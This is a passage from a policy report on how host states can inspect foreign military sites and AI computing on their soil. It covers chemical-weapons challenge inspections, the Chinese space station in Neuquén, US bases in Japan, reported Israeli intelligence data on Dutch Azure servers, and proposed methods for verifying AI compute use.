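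Managed access is the part of this procedure that matters most for secret programmes. The inspected state may protect anything sensitive that is unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only one inspector into a particular room. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. An inspector can then test a wipe from a covered machine for traces of nerve agent without learning what the machine does. Information barriers apply the same idea to other kinds of secret. These devices measure a secret object and display only an agreed yes or no.

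If the state covers an object or keeps a room closed, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the object or room has no connection with the suspected breach. For instance, it could lift a corner of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The convention also forbids the state to use national security as an excuse for hiding a breach.

Another tool is random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings and the state opens them. Suppose a base has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors may pick five. If the state has spread a forbidden activity over four buildings, the inspectors have about a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one of those four. If the activity is all in one building, the chance is only 25 per cent. The method works much better against a large programme than a small one, and relies on the inspectors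 making their choice before the state can move anything.

### Nobody has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Some members have nonetheless suspected violations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantánamo Bay, a US base on Cuban territory, but has not requested an inspection.

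States have preferred less confrontational methods. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements. In November 2026 Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russia was using riot-control agents on the battlefield, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

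The accuser takes a considerable risk. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident that a site contains chemical weapons, and that inspectors would find them half the time if they were there. The inspection then has a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing. If that happens, the accuser should still be about 54 per cent confident that the weapons exist, but the accused will say that the OPCW has cleared it. The accuser will also have revealed some of its intelligence, and it can expect a challenge in return.

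The procedure may deter violations because any member could demand an inspection. That is hard to test from outside, and the threat has probably weakened with disuse. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for inspectors to use. Inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, so those who have trained for a challenge inspection tend to leave without having done one.

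### Does inspection give secrets away?

Governments often object that inspectors will see secrets unrelated to the inspection. A missile base has codes, communications equipment and guard routines that are legitimately secret, and an inspector who notices them cannot forget them. An inspection can also be a pretext. For example, a state might allege a treaty breach to get a look at an aircraft in the next hangar.

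The treaties are fairly good evidence against the strong version of this objection, that no state could let outsiders into a secret site. During the Cold War, the United States agreed to let Soviet officers into missile bases while allied escorts watched, and the inspections ran for their full 13 years. Governments would probably have tried to end them sooner if they had thought they were losing important secrets. The OPCW has also inspected commercial chemical plants for decades, although their owners have trade secrets to protect.

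Managed access has a weaker record at the kind of site where it would matter most. States rehearsed it while negotiating the convention, and a United Nations list of conference papers includes a Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection from June 1992. But a trial is easier than a real inspection because the host has nothing to hide and no accuser to worry about. Nobody knows how a government would behave if inspectors wanted to look under a cover at a secret laboratory and the government thought the accuser was using the inspection to gather information.

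Treaty inspectors also have narrow questions to answer, such as whether a hangar contains a tank or a sample contains nerve agent, and they can answer them without learning much else. A host that wants to know what a foreign intelligence system is for has a much broader question, and any full answer will reveal something secret. Managed access is therefore good evidence that a sending state could prove some specific things to its host, such as the absence of a particular weapon, but not that it could safely explain a whole programme.

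### The Chinese station in Neuquén

The treaty inspections mostly served other states. Argentina has had to decide for itself how to check a Chinese-run space station in the Patagonian province of Neuquén. Its 35-metre dish antenna communicates with spacecraft on lunar and deep-space missions. The operator is CLTC, a Chinese agency that answers to the armed forces, as Ámbito's *La disputa entre EEUU y China llega otra vez a Neuquén* explains. China says the station is entirely civilian.

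Argentina and China signed the agreements between 2012 and 2014, and the station opened in 2018. China has about 200 hectares tax-free for 50 years, according to Río Negro's *Base espacial china en Neuquén*. Argentina's space agency, CONAE, gets at least 10 per cent of the antenna's time for its own research, according to a paper from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house of Argentina's parliament. Argentina also promised in the contract that it "will not interfere" with the station's normal activities, and El Cronista's *Los secretos en torno a la base china en Argentina* lists this promise among the obstacles to access.

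In 2016 Argentina and China added a commitment that the station would be for civilian use only. A US House committee argued in February 2026 that they seemed to have set up no way to supervise this. Argentina replied that its space agency, CONAE, does have ways to supervise the station, according to Canal 26's *Base espacial china en Neuquén* (2026). Both may be right, because Ámbito reports that CONAE has only one or two technicians there. The site is remote, and few people seem to want the job.

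In April 2024 an unnamed member of President Javier Milei's cabinet complained that China had received territory "where Argentina can virtually not enter", the Buenos Aires Times (2024) reported. An Argentine team inspected the site that same month. It included people from the foreign ministry, CONAE and the communications regulator, and representatives of the Chinese embassy and the provincial government accompanied it. Officials also inspected a similar European station in Mendoza province, which made the inspections look less like a favour to Washington. The foreign ministry later announced that the activities officials had seen matched the agreed peaceful purposes.

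The cabinet source was evidently exaggerating, since Argentine officials had visited occasionally for years. The finding was also narrower than it sounded. Although the visitors could confirm that the antenna was there and that the equipment suited a deep-space station, they could not easily tell what signals it had received the week before. A regulator can measure a transmitting antenna's signal from outside, but a receiving antenna gives off almost nothing, so evidence of what it received would have to come from the station's own logs.

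One technical argument in China's favour, which has had some attention, is that the station's 110-tonne dish turns too slowly to follow a spy satellite in low orbit, which crosses the sky in minutes. An engineer makes this argument in a newspaper column, *La radiografía técnica definitiva de la estación espacial China en Neuquén* (Vidal, 2026). He helped to set up the original arrangement with CLTC, so he is not a neutral witness, but the argument is plausible. It does not rule out military use, because a slow antenna could listen quite well to geostationary satellites, which hardly move as seen from the ground and include many military communications satellites. Vidal also asks why nobody in Washington worries about the European station, which has a very similar dish. The likely answer is that the European Space Agency is a civilian body and CLTC is not.

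China later asked to install new equipment, including more sensitive receivers, mass data storage and faster network switches. The foreign ministry passed the request to the defence ministry, and the Argentine Air Force assessed it. The Air Force found a substantial upgrade, with possible military as well as scientific uses, that would let the station pick up weaker signals and process more data. It found no evidence of a new antenna, and the upgrade would not be visible from the road.

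The Air Force recommended that Argentina approve nothing automatically. It wanted a detailed inventory, a description of the final system, and technical inspections before and after installation. It also wanted China to report any later change to the station's hardware, software or connections. Ámbito reported the request in August 2026, when it was still under consideration. These conditions suit a changing installation better than the 2024 visit did, because an inspector with an inventory can look for differences. But Argentina would have found them easier to obtain before it handed over the land.

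### Spills and soil at American bases in Japan

Japan has tried to secure access to American bases for the limited purpose of environmental checks. In September 2015 it signed an agreement with the United States that supplements the 1960 agreement on American forces. Japanese officials can ask to enter a base after a recent spill, or to survey land that the United States is about to return. After a spill, they ask once the Americans have told them about it, and the Americans can refuse if a visit would disrupt operations or endanger security.

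The agreement has worked for some spills. In April 2020 a large quantity of firefighting foam containing PFOS, a toxic chemical that persists in soil and water, escaped from the Marine Corps air station at Futenma, in Okinawa. Foam drifted through nearby streets, so the spill could not be denied, and Japanese officials were on the base within a week. In December 2024 officials entered Yokota air base, near Tokyo, after the Americans told Japan about a leak of contaminated water there in August.

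The procedure covers only recent spills that the US forces have reported, so it does not apply to older pollution. Okinawa's prefectural government found PFOS in rivers and groundwater around several bases and began asking in 2016 to look for the source inside Kadena air base, where the best evidence would be. The US forces did not let it in. Okinawa would have had a stronger case for access in Germany, where federal, state and local officials may enter a base after giving notice.

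The Americans reasonably argue that local authorities could use pollution as a pretext for campaigning against a base, which many people in Okinawa want closed. That is a reason to limit what visitors may do, perhaps to taking soil samples at agreed places with an American escort, but it hardly justifies letting the state that may have caused the pollution decide whether anyone can look for it.

### Getting in, understanding and acting

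A host state needs both a right of entry and the skill to understand the site. Okinawa's scientists know how to test soil for PFOS but could not get into Kadena. Argentina's officials got into the Neuquén station, but a short tour was unlikely to show them how it was being used. A host that has negotiated hard for entry may neglect skill, which takes longer to acquire. A government can sign an access agreement in a month, but it may need years to train an engineer who can read a receiver's logs, get that engineer a security clearance and persuade them to live in Patagonia.

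The host must also be free to act on what it finds. If Argentine inspectors had found a military receiver in 2024, their government would have had to weigh its relations with China against American pressure, under a contract that forbids interference with the station's normal work. A government in that position may prefer an inspection that finds nothing, and it can make that more likely by sending people who do not know what to look for. CFE inspectors did not have this problem because they reported to a government that wanted to know what was at the site.

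A host can make it politically easier to act on what inspectors find by agreeing the consequences in advance. Argentina and China could agree that if inspectors find an item that is not on the inventory, Argentina's approval of the new equipment lapses and the item is disconnected until China has explained it. Argentine ministers would then be applying a rule that China had accepted, which is much easier than starting a dispute over a single piece of equipment. The same clause would suit a foreign data centre, provided the inventory covered software as well as hardware.

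## Why an AI programme is hard for a host to see

With the inventory that the Argentine Air Force wanted for Neuquén, an inspector could spot new equipment. A classified AI programme may never need any, because it could run on computers already in the inventory. The host could check every serial number each morning and still not notice when those computers were first used to select targets.

Missiles and prisons are easier to find than an AI programme because they need so much physical support. The Americans had to bring the warheads at Thule in by air or sea, then store and guard them. The CIA's prison in Poland needed aircraft, vans and cooperative airport staff, and at least one former prisoner took Poland to court. A system that sorts intercepted phone calls can receive the calls and send out its results by cable. The people it affects may live on another continent and never learn which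 country the computers were in.

### Training and running

Training a leading model is the hardest stage to hide. The chips have to combine their results every few seconds, so the operator normally puts them in one building, or in a few sites joined by very fast cables. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a training run on 50,000 chips needs 75 megawatts day and night for weeks, about what the homes of a fair-sized city use.

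One copy of the finished model might run on a single server with eight chips. On the same assumption, that server draws 12 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles. Even that server may be outside the host's territory. An officer at a foreign base can type a question into a laptop and get the answer from a model thousands of kilometres away. The host would then have no AI system to inspect, although AI-assisted operations were taking place on its soil.

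It can also be unclear which state is the host. At Thule it was clearly Denmark, because the bombs were on Danish territory. An AI programme may have its model weights in one country, its intelligence data in a second, its officers in a third and its targets in a fourth. Each government can then say, perhaps with some justification, that the important part is somewhere else.

### A weather room that begins to choose targets

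In an invented case, a small coastal state lets an ally install 50 servers in a spare hall at its weather institute. They run an AI model that uses satellite images and buoy readings to forecast wind and waves for the ally's ships, and the institute gets the forecasts too. Ministers approve the plan, an engineer checks the servers against the delivery list, and everyone involved has so far told the truth.

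Two years later the ally goes to war, and its technicians, working from their own country, send a second model down the same cable. If the weights take up one terabyte and the line carries ten gigabits a second, they arrive in under a quarter of an hour. The servers then receive drone pictures and intercepted calls as well as buoy readings, and send back lists of buildings to attack. Nobody has entered the hall or moved anything in it. The electricity bill goes up because the chips now run for longer than the two hours a day the forecasts needed, but if the institute asks, the ally can say it is making more detailed forecasts.

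The host still knows that the computers are present, but it knows nothing about their use. Its belief about their purpose is now only half true, and it has little reason to doubt that belief because the forecasts keep arriving on time. An inspection would not help much. If the targeting work runs for three hours a day, an inspector who arrives at a random time has a one in eight chance of being there while it runs, and even then the servers would look the same as at any other hour.

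The servers can do almost any work that fits on them, whereas the radar on the headland could only detect what was in the sky. The host therefore cannot list all the purposes it should worry about. A permit that describes only the hardware would not stop the ally from putting the servers to a new use. A permit that limits their purpose would at least make the new use a breach, though the host would still have to discover it.

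With a general-purpose model, the ally would not need to send a second file. The same weights can summarise a rainfall report or a batch of intercepted calls, depending on the operator's written instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI sells its chatbot, Grok, to the public. In a legal filing quoted by Mother Jones, the Pentagon's chief AI officer wrote that Grok had helped the department attack 2,000 separate targets in four days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The filing supported xAI's attempt to avoid permitting rules, so its author had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. But if the figure is roughly right, the Americans were attacking a new target about every three minutes, too fast for any host to have approved each one.

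### What the press reported about Israeli data in the Netherlands

The Dutch government learned from a newspaper in August 2025 that it might be hosting part of a foreign intelligence programme. The Guardian and two partner outlets had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine, one of the partners, reported in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out storage and computing over the internet.

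Before it used Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and sources described the aim as "a million calls an hour". The investigation reported that at a meeting in late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area within Azure. Microsoft replied that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that its dealings with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians.

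The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Guardian's reporter told The Irish Times (2025) that the Irish share was only 1 per cent. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so the reporters could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200. Many articles repeated the figure of 200 million hours of audio, but that figure converts the whole amount of data into hours and does not show that all of it was phone calls.

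Even a collection this large takes up little room. It would fit on 575 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, and three copies would fit in a handful of cabinets. A Dutch official who walked through the data centre would have had no reason to stop at them.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) adds, citing press reports, that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate the material it had collected, and could compare the results with its AI targeting systems. One of those systems, Lavender, reportedly scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based partly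 on intercepted calls. It is therefore plausible that data from Dutch servers contributed to strikes, but nobody has published evidence connecting a particular recording to a particular strike.

After the investigation came out, the Israeli army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. Within two months, Microsoft's own findings made the denial very hard to believe.

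### What Microsoft confirmed

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, and said that its terms of service prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The company's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He confirmed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore shut off certain services to a unit within the ministry, but did not name the unit.

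The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and did not open the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft, which owned the servers, could therefore confirm that the Israeli ministry was using them, but it did not confirm the 11,500 terabytes, the phone calls or the air strikes.

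Microsoft's decision to cut off services is still some evidence of what the files contained. In 2023 the company expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Before the final report, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. A company would not normally give up such a customer unless it thought the terms had probably been broken. However, Microsoft was also under pressure from employees and investors, which might have led it to the same decision on weaker evidence.

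By then the data had probably left the Netherlands. The Guardian reported that the army seemed to have moved it out of the country soon after the first article, and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, sent Ireland's data protection regulator internal Microsoft screenshots from whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group alleged that the transfer began on 7 August, the day after the first article, and that Microsoft had raised the limits on how much data the military could move at once. Microsoft opened its formal review eight days after the alleged start of the transfer.

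Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer its data in August, and that Microsoft had "in no way impeded" the investigation. This confirms that a transfer took place, although Microsoft did not name the customer. The allegation about the limits is also plausible, because sending 11,500 terabytes in eight days would require a continuous rate of about 133 gigabits a second, more than 13 times the capacity of the line in the weather example.

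Microsoft may well be right that the transfer did not hinder its own review, since it had decided not to open the files. But a Dutch prosecutor with a warrant would have needed the files to still be there.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September, and nobody had looked at the customer's content at any stage. Microsoft promised closer review of national security contracts before it signs them, regular policy reviews, better guidance for staff, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

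Microsoft also promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with an Israeli clearance could know what a customer was storing and be forbidden to tell head office. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was, but could easily work it out.

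The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that Microsoft had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. "Microsoft knew" could therefore mean that headquarters knew or only that the subsidiary did, and "Denmark knew" was similarly ambiguous in 1968.

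### What the Dutch and Irish governments knew

There is no sign that either government knew about the data before the press did. Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* reports that in August 2025 the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, told parliament he did not know what kind of data was on the servers and would ask for more information. Any criminal case would be a matter for prosecutors.

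The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, gave a fuller answer on 23 September in reply to written questions from Christine Teunissen, a member of parliament (*Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Karremans could not tell whether the data was in the Microsoft centre at Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. Data centres have no duty to tell the Dutch authorities what kind of data they store. His ministry had asked Microsoft, which said that it could not confirm the location either, and he had no legal power to investigate. He said that he knew of no contracts, security arrangements or oversight for foreign military and intelligence data in Dutch data centres.

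Two days later, Microsoft told its employees that it had found evidence of Israeli storage in the Netherlands.

Karremans also wrote that there was no reason to think that other data centres were involved. This was weak reassurance, because he had just explained that he could not tell what the data centre named in the press was storing. He denied that the Netherlands was complicit in any violations, arguing that complicity requires a state to give aid or assistance. That is a reasonable legal position, since a company had rented out the space and the Dutch state had provided nothing. But it also means that a foreign military can use a country's territory through an ordinary commercial contract without the host government having to answer for it.

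On 11 September, Teunissen, Van Baarle and Dobbe (2025) had already asked parliament for more in *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s*. They proposed that the government commission an independent inquiry into the storage and use of the data, and suspend the planned expansion of the data centre until it had the results.

Ireland had less of the data but more regulatory power, because Microsoft has its European headquarters there and the Irish regulator is therefore responsible for enforcing EU data protection law on the company. Karremans mentioned a similar problem with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the supervising authority may be in a different country from the data centre. The act protects customers' privacy by not letting governments oblige hosting companies to search stored material for illegal activity. But a company that learns of such activity and fails to act risks liability,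 which gives it a reason not to look.

The Irish enterprise department did not respond to The Irish Times in August. The Journal's *Questions for Ireland as investigation reveals Microsoft data centre use* quoted Lynn Boylan, an opposition member of the European Parliament, who accused the government of letting data centres help commit crimes against humanity. Microsoft's Irish spokesperson did not comment on what the Irish sites were storing. In December the regulator said only that the complaint was "under assessment".

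Before August 2025 both governments seem simply not to have known. After that, the Dutch government did at least ask the company, so it would be unfair to say that it chose not to know. If it leaves the law as it is, it will have less excuse for not knowing next time. A duty to report every kind of stored data would be intrusive and often impossible to meet, because customers encrypt their files. Requiring data centres to report large foreign military customers would be much easier, since a company normally knows whom it bills.

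### Why a state would put its computers abroad

Unit 8200 went to Microsoft because its own servers were full. It was apparently not trying to save money, since one source said buying its own equipment would have cost much less. Some people in the unit were uneasy about keeping secret material overseas. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Israeli officials were therefore discussing how Dutch law might affect the project about three years before Dutch ministers learned of it.

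Other states have similar reasons for going abroad. A large data centre needs a strong grid connection and a lot of land, and a foreign site may have both years earlier than one at home. A cloud company may already have the right chips installed there. Allies may want the investment, and a host that depends on the same computers has a reason to protect them.

Public opinion at home can also matter, and data centres have become very unpopular in the United States. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem*, recommend partnerships with other countries, and argue that American companies and politicians must also rebuild trust in AI at home to stay ahead of China. Partnerships could add electricity and land fairly quickly, but people living near the foreign data centres may come to dislike them for the same reasons Americans do.

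The host also runs a military risk that its ministers may not know about. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An attack would also harm the host. An enemy that cannot tell a military workload from a commercial one may attack on suspicion, so a host could suffer even if its data centre does only civilian work.

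For the sending state, the host's courts and regulators are a risk too. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had already moved much of their cloud computing to those two companies. The Dutch can be fairly satisfied with the move if they only wanted the programme off their soil, but it does not help the Palestinians whose calls the army recorded.

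### Military work in commercial buildings

In 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to lease land to private data-centre developers. In March 2026, according to Mother Jones, the Pentagon selected the Carlyle Group and CyrusOne to build very large data centres on federal land in Texas and Utah. Congress has attached few conditions. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill contains only one rule on these centres, which would ban Chinese-built components. The Army objected that this would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital.

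These sites are in the United States, so no host state is involved. If the Pentagon did the same at its bases abroad, a commercial tenant could be inside an area that the host's officials need permission to enter. The Pentagon could also take part of the rent in computing time. The same machines might then serve a bank and a military targeting staff at different times of day. Both the company and the military could give the host an accurate but incomplete description of the building.

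The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes a plan under which companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until now the models have been used to analyse classified documents, including for targeting in Iran, but have not been trained on them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intends to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

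A model trained on surveillance reports may be able to reproduce parts of them, so the Pentagon would presumably classify its weights too. If a host asked to examine the model, originator control would then apply to the whole file, even if most of its training text was public. The host would also struggle to identify the model from outside, because the secret version could be exactly the same size as the public one and run on the same servers.

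### Large sites are hard to hide

A state would still struggle to build a major training centre secretly in another country. The proposed data centre in Texas could need more electricity than the city of El Paso, according to Mother Jones. Developers of a project that size have to apply for a grid connection and bring in builders for months or years, so the host would know about the site long before the first chip arrived. The site's power supply would also give the host a rough idea of how much computing it could do.

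A data centre is easier for a host to see than the site in the Iraqi desert, where a landing strip and some tents were enough. But the host may not know who is using it. Members of parliament were debating the expansion of the well-known data centre at Middenmeer while they were still trying to find out what was inside. A sending state could also train its model at home and put only the finished copy on the host's territory, where a few servers would be enough to run it.

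A host therefore has the most influence while the developer still needs something from it, such as land, power or a permit. It could make the grid connection conditional on the developer naming its large foreign government customers and reporting new ones. The Dutch motion tried to use this influence late, by holding up the expansion. Microsoft could not move a building out of the country within weeks, as the Israeli military could with its files.

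## Checking AI computing at known sites and finding hidden ones

A host that makes a developer name its large foreign government customers still has to check whether the list is true and complete. Researchers have designed dozens of ways to check claims about AI computing, mostly for a future treaty under which rivals such as the United States and China would limit dangerous AI development. No government runs such a system yet. Apart from some trials with satellite images and commercial inspections, the methods are designs and prototypes.

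*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways a state might cheat, by lying about its work at a declared site or by keeping a site secret. It describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start on those three fairly soon, but a determined cheat could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

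Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think most of the technology needs years of research, but note that physical access can often substitute for it. That is encouraging for a host state, which may be able to secure access before anyone builds the site.

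But the proposals only partly suit a host's needs. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of advanced chips working for months, roughly the scale of a leading AI company's work. The 50 servers in the invented weather institute would be far too few for the proposals to cover, even while they were being used to choose targets.

### Counting the chips

The easiest check is an inventory. Inspectors compare the chips with a declared list and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips without being seen. Scher and Thiergart think states could start doing this immediately. An inventory shows how much computing capacity a site has, but not what the chips are doing. It exposes fairly little sensitive information, mainly the type of chip and the layout of the halls.

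Chip makers and export officials already count chips to stop the most advanced ones reaching China in breach of American export controls. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved what happened to the rest. These figures appear in *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its known data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. In both comparisons, import records revealed the discrepancy.

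Inspectors can also be wrong about what they are counting. The US Department of Justice alleges that smugglers set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the American manufacturer's inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two of the conspirators using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas, and that the same replicas later fooled a US Commerce Department audit.

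If that is true, the inspectors should have switched some of the servers on. They could choose machines at random and have each one run a set calculation. If 5 per cent of the servers were fakes, testing 45 would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling could work even on a world scale. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), if there were 2.5 billion relevant chips, inspectors who examined 580,000 a year would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000.

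Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from computers at known places, and a quick reply would show that it was nearby, because signals take time to travel. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could fake them from elsewhere, so the chips would probably have to be more secure than current ones. This method would be more useful to a distant partner state than to a host whose inspectors can see the chips.

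### What a 20-megawatt site can do

Knowing a site's power supply also lets a host estimate how much computing it can do. Suppose a site supplies 20 megawatts to its computers, and each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network equipment. The site can then run at most about 11,800 chips. Suppose also that each chip can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run achieves 35 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

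11,800 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

These inputs are plausible for current hardware. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power needs of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, including their servers and switches, at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The H100 is an older chip that researchers still use as a unit of computing power, and it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chip in the example is more than twice as fast and uses slightly more power, as one would expect of a later generation. With H100s instead, the site could run about 13,300 chips but would do only half as much computing.

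Real data centres are less efficient than the example assumes. By Epoch AI's figures, four of the largest have between 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents for each megawatt that reaches the computers, compared with about 1,340 in the example. Epoch AI also estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the power the computers use. If the 20 megawatts had to supply the whole site, the computers would get only 13 to 17 megawatts. At the efficiency of those four data centres, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The original figure is therefore a sensible upper estimate for now, although better chips or less precise arithmetic would raise it.

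The estimate sets an upper limit on the size of any training run the site could have carried out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists draft international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This site would reach the lowest limit in about 30 hours and the highest in nearly three and a half years. A host could therefore be fairly sure that nobody had broken the highest limit in the past year using that site alone. But sites in several countries could share a training run, and Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

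A host cannot tell from this estimate what the computing was for. The same total could come from training a weather model, training a targeting model, or running a model that the ally trained at home. Military work might also use only a tiny part of the total. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or word fragment it processes. Even with the chips running at only a tenth of their top speed, it could process about 100 million call transcripts of 1,000 words each in one-thousandth of the site's time over 90 days. A host could not expect to notice such a small share in the electricity bill.

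### Measuring and sorting the work

To learn more about what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to take measurements while the chips are running. Power meters are the simplest instruments for this. In a method called compute accounting, the operator declares every job its chips have done, and inspectors compare the total with how much the chips have been working. If the declared jobs account for 95 per cent of that work, only about 5 per cent is left for anything else.

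Power meters exist, but Baker and colleagues list predicting power use from workloads as an open problem. The readings could also be militarily sensitive. If the servers' power use always peaked on the night before an air strike, anyone with the readings would have warning of the next one.

Network taps could intercept the data that chips send each other and compare it with the declared work. They would give inspectors much better evidence than a power meter, but the data could include the model itself, so both governments would have to trust the tap to keep the data inside and report only discrepancies. Engineers would need to design these taps or adapt existing ones, and the most secure versions would need new hardware around the chips.

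Inspectors might also try to classify workloads from outside, for example by using the heavy data traffic between chips to distinguish training a model from running one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements like power use would be enough to catch a well-resourced state disguising its work, although temporary access to the code would help.

They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. An operator might link 128 chips closely to each other but give the group only a low-capacity outside connection, enough for text answers but not for a training run shared with other groups. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the equipment but would not have to see any code. Minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

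A slow data line would also have made it harder to misuse the weather institute's servers. The ally's second model arrived in under a quarter of an hour, but at one megabit a second it would have taken about three months. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from a Californian AI safety institute, considers a rate of five kilobits a second, at which even a medium-sized model would take over three years. But satellite images for the forecasts would also have arrived slowly, and a technician could still have carried the second model in on a drive. The method therefore suits systems that need little outside data, at sites where the host can control what people bring in.

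Somebody usually has to see the content of the work to establish what it is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain AI research. Twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, eight concern secret projects, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The 28 include software that reads an organisation's code, filters that read everything users type into a model, and full-time auditors.

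Such auditors have a precedent in the American nuclear industry, where the regulator has kept resident inspectors at every power plant since 1978. The Australians who run shifts at Pine Gap are in a similar position. An auditor who saw an AI system's inputs and outputs could soon tell weather forecasts from target lists, but would also learn what the targets were.

### Repeating a sample of the computation

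Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the computation on computers they trust, and check that the results match the saved copies. A match would be good evidence that the declared run took place and produced the declared model. Inspectors would also need compute accounting to rule out other work on the same chips.

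The ally would have to put its most valuable secrets, including the weights, into a computer it did not fully control. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides have vetted, from which only a brief result could leave. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar neutral data centre. Somebody would still have to build these facilities. Chips also do not always produce exactly the same result twice, and a dishonest operator could design code or data to pass the test.

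The amount of computing needed might also put off a small host. Repeating 1 per cent of the 90-day run in the example would take 100 chips of the same type about three and a half months.

### Hidden rooms

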